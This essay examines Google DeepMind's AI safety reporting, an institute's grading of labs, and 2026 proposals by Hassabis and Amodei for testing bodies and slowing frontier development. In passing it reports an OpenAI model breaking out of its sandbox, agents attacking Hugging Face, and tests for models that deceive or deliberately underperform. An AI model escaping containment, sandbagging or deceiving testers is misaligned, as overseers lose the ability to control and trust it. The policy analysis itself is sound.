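In late March 2025, a few days before that paper came out, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and described it as its most capable model yet. It published no safety report with the model. According to Fortune (2025), critics said this broke promises Google had made at a White House meeting in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

Google replied that the release was experimental and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. It published a short account in mid-April and a fuller one, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), later that year. The label "experimental" is a poor excuse, because the public could already use the model. The delay does not show that Google had skipped the tests, but a safety report is most useful before or at release, when outsiders can still object. A company that is late with a document may also be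 late with something more important when it is under more pressure.

Google's reporting then improved. It published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* in November 2025, the same month it released the model. At that time, the framework covered weapons of mass destruction, hacking, AI research and manipulation, and included what Google called an exploratory approach to misalignment.

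Google also limited the release of Gemini 4. At the end of September 2026, it showed Argon to its cybersecurity partners but withheld the model from the public because of safety concerns, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google had spent the summer behind its rivals and badly needed a success, so withholding Argon was probably a sacrifice. But Anthropic had already restricted Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws, earlier that year.

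Two weeks later, on 13 October, Google explained its precautions in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from the same month, covers much more than the reports critics had waited for in 2025. It has sections on testing by outside organisations, on monitoring the model as it works, and on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms in them. The last topic is directly relevant to Hassabis's worry about deception.

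On 28 October Google announced an even stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) advertised the model's skill at cybersecurity and long tasks, two abilities that feature in Hassabis's warnings. Google's framework calls for a fresh assessment of any new frontier model, and of any new version whose abilities could undermine the earlier safety argument. But the announcement came only four weeks after Google first showed Argon to its partners, a fast pace for a company whose chief scientist wants more time to understand each step.

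### How outsiders grade the company

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, organised the 2023 moratorium letter that Hassabis refused to sign. It published its latest index in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, then graded the companies against fixed standards, and the institute averaged their marks on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

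| Area | Main criteria | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testers | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, incidents, privacy, military use | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | How the company identifies, treats and governs risks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | Plans and research for controlling advanced AI | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
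| Governance | Company structure, protection for whistleblowers | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | Openness, incident reports, stance on regulation | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall | | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |

The other four did badly too. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Google DeepMind's worst mark was for existential safety, the area closest to Hassabis's warnings. The reviewers found that even the three leading companies had no explicit strategy for controlling very advanced AI, and credited them mainly for their research. Google DeepMind has published 145 pages on the subject, so this seems harsh, but listing promising methods doesn't show that they will work in time.

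The reviewers could not tell which body inside Google could halt a release without executives' agreement. They also wanted an independent audit. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google DeepMind had not published its whistleblowing policy. The reviewers did praise its updated framework and its watermarks for AI-generated content.

Their most personal criticism was that Google's conduct in politics did not match Hassabis's public messages. They described the company as "largely uncooperative on policy". They finished collecting evidence before he proposed a standards body in July, but a proposal from him would not have answered a complaint about how Google acts.

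Google DeepMind said the institute's 2025 index left out much of the company's safety work. The institute accepts part of this criticism. It relies mostly on what companies disclose, so it cannot judge, for example, how well they protect their models from theft, and it may undervalue a good safety culture. The panel also included people who were already alarmed about AI, which may explain why all the grades are low, but not why Google came third.

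Google's rank matters a good deal to Hassabis's argument. If Google stopped, Anthropic and OpenAI would probably gain the most, and both scored higher than Google's 2.01. The researchers who left Google in the summer of 2026 mostly went to those two companies, and many customers would probably do the same. A competitor chosen at random would probably make the industry less careful, because the other eight companies average about 1.2. On this evidence, the worry that a careless builder would take over applies much more to xAI and DeepSeek than to Anthropic and OpenAI.

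The gap between Google and OpenAI is small, and an index of published practices is a rough guide to which companies would behave well in a crisis. But the index gives no reason to think AGI would be safer under Google's control than under Anthropic's.

### Whether rivals followed Google's example

A company that is no more careful than its closest rivals could still do good by raising everyone's standards, and frontier safety policies are a natural place to look for this. METR, a research group that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and a developer first tried one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The paper lists twelve companies with such a policy. Google was only the third to adopt one, after Anthropic and OpenAI. It published its framework in the same month as an international summit in Seoul where many companies promised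 to write one, so much of the later spread is probably due more to governments than to Google's example.

Google has added its own ideas by treating harmful manipulation as a risk that might require stronger safeguards and tying each threshold to a level of security. The reviewers noted that Meta, by contrast, had left manipulation out of its tests.

Bad examples seem to have spread more easily. One reviewer blamed Anthropic for undermining safety frameworks "across the board" when it replaced its promise to pause unilaterally with one that depended on its competitors. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened such promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built anything durable to replace it. The timing does not prove that the companies copied one another,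 since all were under the same pressure. But this pattern is the opposite of what Hassabis needs, a leading company whose caution makes the others more cautious.

The best example of DeepMind's influence dates from 2017, when its researchers, including Legg, worked with Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI on a way to train AI using people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers now widely use versions of that method to make chatbots follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The method also made chatbots far more useful, which helped start the commercial race that Hassabis regrets.

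DeepMind achieved this in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, when it had no chatbot to sell. It had money, computers and excellent researchers, and it published what they found. Some safety research does need access to the newest models, especially research on whether they deceive their testers. But the 2017 work spread because other developers found it useful, and DeepMind did not have to be ahead of its competitors for that to happen.

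## Whether companies and governments can agree on limits

Hassabis wants rules that bind every leading developer, and has never claimed that Google can make AGI safe by itself. Google's safeguards are no stricter than those of its closest rivals, so his case for building AGI depends heavily on whether anyone writes such rules. His proposals have become more practical and less international over the years.

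### The international bodies he had in mind

Hassabis wanted scientists from many countries to finish AGI together in a CERN-like laboratory. By 2025 he was pairing this proposal with an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which would look for dangerous projects elsewhere. The laboratory needed the inspectorate because a careful joint project achieves little if somebody outside it can race ahead. Hassabis also wanted a political body, a sort of technical United Nations, in which many countries would decide how to use the results.

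Countries declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors visit to measure it, seal it and monitor it with cameras. If the measurements don't match the declaration, the agency can report the country to the UN Security Council. AI inspectors could count chips in much the same way, since a frontier model needs a huge number of them in large buildings that are hard to hide. But they would struggle to tell whether the chips were being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. A finished model is also a set of files, which a thief can copy without removing the originals.

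Such a body would also take time to set up. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA was established in July 1957. If governments started on an AI inspectorate now and worked at the same speed, it would open in mid-2030, after the 2028 or 2029 date when Hassabis expects AGI.

### The standards body he proposed in July 2026

On 14 July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body to test frontier models before their release. The country could start this alone. He modelled the body on FINRA, the American stockbrokers' regulator. FINRA is a private organisation, but brokers must join it to do business with the public, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

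AI companies would provide most of the money, because the body would have to pay for top engineers and a great deal of computing power. But Hassabis told Axios that he wanted independent members to have a majority on the board, among them winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. People from industry, government and the open-source community would hold the other seats.

The testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Where national security was involved, they would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories. They would also check whether AI agents tried to deceive people or get around their safeguards, and whether models reasoned in language humans could read. At first the companies would help design the tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Hassabis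 suggested updating the tests about every three months.

At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Hassabis set no date for this requirement, though he wrote that it "could quickly follow". He told Axios he hoped the body would be operating before the end of 2026.

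The rules could apply to any frontier model, Chinese or American, open or closed. Hassabis was particularly worried about open models. He told Axios that within 18 months, or by January 2028, they might have today's hacking abilities and much more dangerous biological and nuclear ones, and that no government could then control them. But he added that the major laboratories' future models would be dangerous too.

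Open models are a problem for this plan because their makers can't recall them and users can remove their safeguards. A sensible tester would therefore have to judge each one as if it had no safeguards. That would be a much harder test than the one Gemini faced, and Hassabis did not say whether he wanted it.

He exempted every model below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, which partly answers the complaint that safety rules favour large companies. The body would define the frontier with benchmarks and update them as AI improved. A model good enough at biology to be dangerous in 2027 will be just as dangerous in 2030, but by then it may score below the frontier, and anyone could release a new one like it without a test.

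During the voluntary stage, a company could release a model that failed. Under the compulsory rules, it could not deploy the model in the United States, but Hassabis did not specify a fine or other penalty, or say whether the company would have to stop using the model internally.

### What critics made of it

His rivals were surprisingly supportive. Kahn reported that Sam Altman called the proposal "thoughtful" and Elon Musk thought it a good starting point. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, endorsed it, as did Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division. The first stage would be voluntary and require at most a month's notice from companies that took part, so the rivals' praise is weak evidence of how they would treat a compulsory test.

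Yoshua Bengio, the AI pioneer, understood why Hassabis had started with voluntary tests but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies met the standards. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that "self-regulation is not viable".

FINRA's history partly supports them. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to obey the rules. Fines would deter an AI company even less, because being first with a new model can be worth billions. Barring a model from the American market is a much heavier penalty, so deterrence depends largely on whether testing becomes compulsory.

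The proposal also barely covers what companies do before release. A critic in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that much of the risk comes from models that companies use internally. The OpenAI model that broke out of its sandbox in 2026 was unreleased, so a test in the last month before launch would have come too late to prevent the escape.

The same critic doubted that the body could order a slowdown, check that companies were obeying it or punish those that weren't. Hassabis had mentioned this power only briefly, writing that the system "could be ratcheted up" if the danger grew, which might include "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". He did not say what evidence would trigger it or who would decide. This is a large omission, because he thinks that only a joint slowdown can give researchers enough time.

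Others objected to how much influence the companies would have. At a G7 summit shortly before Hassabis's essay, AI executives had asked the leaders to share oversight with them through common standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that the leaders should accept the offer only if governments and civil society help to write the standards and somebody can enforce them. Hassabis's plan partly meets these conditions. It has federal supervision and a mostly independent board, and it could eventually keep a model off the market. But it reserves no seats for consumers, workers or others who would bear the risk.

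He also told Axios that companies would welcome the label of "frontier" laboratory as a "prestige kind of asset". That gives them a reason to volunteer for testing. It would also let them advertise a safety check as proof of how powerful their products are.

### The September call for a slowdown

Two weeks after Hassabis's essay, more than 1,200 staff at the laboratories signed a statement asking for something similar, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories included senior executives and people at Google DeepMind. They wanted the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI down in case this ever became necessary, but did not ask it to use them yet.

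On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development immediately. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. He feared that a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers to come. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave, and he thought that a delay of a year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk, though he offered no figures.

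He proposed three steps, without asking anyone to stop training models. First, every frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees, as bank supervisors do in some banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Third, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states.

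Hassabis replied on X that evening that "Dario's essay points towards the right path forward," Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. He added, "The details need working through, but the direction is correct for meeting this critical ..."

The first of Amodei's steps, bringing in outside evaluators, did not require agreement with anyone. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for its rivals, and Google could have done the same. Hassabis objects to stopping alone because it would hand the lead to a competitor, but letting evaluators in would not have done that. He could no longer order Google to do it, but he could have called for it publicly. His message made no promise on Google's behalf.

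The DeepMind Institute, which opened four days later, gives Hassabis a place to work on the economic and philosophical questions he says technologists should not answer alone. But it belongs to the company whose pace is in question, and it cannot inspect Gemini or delay it. At the Dublin summit in October, he said governments had to balance regulating AI against seizing its opportunities, according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026).

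Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a possible $30 trillion market. Google, by contrast, was behind that autumn, so a slowdown might have given Hassabis time to catch up.

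### Amodei's plan, and whether either would have slowed Google

On 30 November Amodei turned his call into an outline for a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed five principles: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

The two plans differ most in when the rules would become binding and how far they would reach inside a company:

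| | Hassabis, July 2026 | Amodei, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary at first, compulsory later | Compulsory under a new law |
| Main check | Tests in the 30 days before release | Tests, audits and evaluators inside the company |
| Internal use of new models | Encouragement to follow good practice | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next |
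| Slowing the whole industry | Possible "if deemed necessary" | One of the five principles |
| State laws | Not discussed | States free to go further in most areas |

Anthropic had worked out some of the details in an earlier proposal. Companies would report serious security incidents to a federal agency within 15 days and publish a risk report at least every six months, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. They would also have to hire an independent evaluator. To stop companies from choosing a lenient one, the system would rate evaluators and assign them. Hassabis's body could use that idea, because taking a company's money is less of a problem if the company can't choose its evaluator.

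Neither plan calls for a pause. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it ever decided AI could not be built safely. Hassabis has gone further in principle, saying at Davos that he would support a pause if the whole world joined. But Amodei's rules would do more to slow a company down in the meantime.

For example, a laboratory might finish a new model every 120 days and immediately use it to help build the next. Under Hassabis's rules, testers would examine each model for 30 days while the engineers worked on its successor. The public would receive each model a month later than before, but new ones would still arrive every 120 days, and the laboratory would advance as fast as ever. Testing would slow the laboratory only if a model failed or the body called for a general slowdown.

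Suppose the laboratory has to wait 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range, before using each new model. If it could do no useful work during the wait, it would need 195 days per model and would finish fewer than two a year instead of three. The real effect would be smaller, because the engineers could keep using the older model and the wait would apply only when the new one was much stronger. But the delay would still slow development itself, which Hassabis says is moving too fast.

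For Google, a 30-day test would have made no difference in the summer of 2026, when Gemini 3.5 Pro was already months late, but it might have mattered in the autumn. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October. To release it that day after a 30-day review, Google would have had to hand it over by 28 September, before its partners had seen the weaker Argon. Amodei's wait could also have applied to Carbon, if Google had used Argon to help develop it and Argon was enough of an advance on earlier models. Google has not published enough about how it built Carbon for outsiders to tell.

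Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, thinks Amodei's plan is still too weak. He agrees that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every rule. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei simply asserts that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risk very small. Hassabis makes much the same assumption when he writes that human ingenuity can solve any problem. If Amodei and Hassabis are wrong, delaying each model by a few months would mostly postpone the disaster.

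### What Washington will accept

For a short time it looked as if Hassabis might get his standards body. Bloomberg reported in July that the Trump administration was considering a very similar one under the SEC. According to Kahn's summary of that report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the idea, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. Hassabis told Axios that "the noises I've been hearing are very positive".

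The administration had just acted without a procedure. In June it used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to give its next model only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". It showed that an American president can stop a release without a new law. But companies can't plan around a power that has no published rules, and the next president, or the same one a month later, might decide not to use it.

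Chris Fall resigned in July after only about three months as head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models. Kahn reported that the office seemed to have lost influence in a struggle over who should run AI policy. A new body with industry funding could probably hire better engineers, but it would still need a government willing to back its decisions.

On 29 September, industry leaders met Trump at the White House, and six companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies agreed to supervise themselves, promising internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

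Google signed the accord, which promises external audits, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Those audits could be a real improvement for a company whose safety framework doesn't name the people who approve a release. The White House was also considering whether to give the accord legal force. But external auditors can only check a company against the standards it has accepted, and none of the promised measures requires anyone to slow down.

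Trump has since made binding limits look less likely. In November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The first stage of Hassabis's plan might survive that opposition, since the administration had already pushed developers to submit their models a month before release, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*. The compulsory stage, which gives the plan most of its value, probably would not survive. Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, wants to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, and Berkowitz suggested that executives were backing a slowdown partly to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

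Antitrust law is another obstacle to any slowdown that companies arrange among themselves, as the subscribers' lawsuit has shown. Stockbrokers would normally break the law by fixing their commissions together, but in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed it because Congress had given the SEC the job of supervising those rates. Under Hassabis's model, AI companies might get similar protection if a federal agency supervised their slowdown. Congress would probably have to pass a law first, since the SEC has no authority over the speed of AI research.

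### Whether China would join

Hassabis hopes other countries will adopt the American standards. Kahn compared this to drug approval, where many regulators rely on the decisions of the US Food and Drug Administration. A Chinese company that wanted American customers would have to pass the same tests as Google. But ITPro observed that access to American customers is the only incentive Hassabis offered, and it is a weak one for developers who give their models away. It would also not affect a model that a government built for its own army.

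China's government has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries instead of one under American leadership, according to ITPro. In July President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should develop AI together and that none should dominate it. He offered Chinese technology and training to poorer countries, and China is promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi also praised open-source AI, which Hassabis fears will soon be beyond any government's control.

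The United States and China both say they want international rules, but each wants them to come from a body it can influence. Xi's support for openness is compatible with limits on the most dangerous models, but it makes it hard for him to accept an American test that a Chinese company has to pass before it can share its work.

The United States has its own reason to hesitate. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. If the lead is about six months, as Hassabis estimated in January 2026, it is too short for the extra "year or two" that Amodei wants. Chinese companies might also slow down once they had nobody to copy, which would give the Americans more time. But if Hassabis is right, Amodei's plan would need China's help or a much longer lead to achieve its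 main benefit.

Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while denying it advanced chips, and he supports three bills that he hopes would help restrain Chinese AI. One is the Chip Security bill, which as first introduced in 2025 would have required exported chips to have a way of confirming their location. That would also help an inspectorate, which would have to find chips to count them. But Chinese leaders have little reason to help enforce a slowdown designed to keep them behind, so export controls that lengthen the lead over China may also make an agreement less likely.

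A treaty would need some way to detect cheating. Satellites can already reveal large data centres, but they give only a rough idea of the computing power inside, as with Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger, and they cannot show what the chips are computing. Inspectors would have to go inside, check records and perhaps monitor the machines. Both governments would worry about spies, and American companies about losing their methods to a competitor.

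The first nuclear test ban dealt with a similar problem by covering only what each side could check from a distance. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on inspections. An early AI agreement might likewise limit the construction of very large data centres and leave smaller projects alone. Better algorithms would weaken it every year, but it could slow the most expensive training runs without either side having to trust the other's promises.

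That same summer, Washington and Moscow also set up their hotline. In September 2026, around the time of a Chinese state visit, the White House moved to establish a similar hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauded the move. A hotline sets no limits, but it could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. It is also the only concrete result so far on the question that matters most to Hassabis's position.

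In Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (September 2026), Mallaby said that the sooner governments regulate AI the better, and discussed how to talk to China about AI safety. Such talks need not settle which country leads in AI. Neither government wants terrorists to have biological weapons or AI agents to operate out of control in its power grid, and each could warn the other about a failure without revealing how its models work.

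Mallaby also argued that Europe will have to follow the United States. Since most frontier AI companies are American, this supports Hassabis's decision to start in Washington. It also means Europe may be waiting for a government that has said it does not want strong rules.

The global pact that Hassabis endorsed on 1 December was a British proposal. Britain has few frontier developers, but it has brought China and the United States together before. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, both signed a declaration recognising that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. They could agree on the danger because the declaration did not require either country to limit anything.
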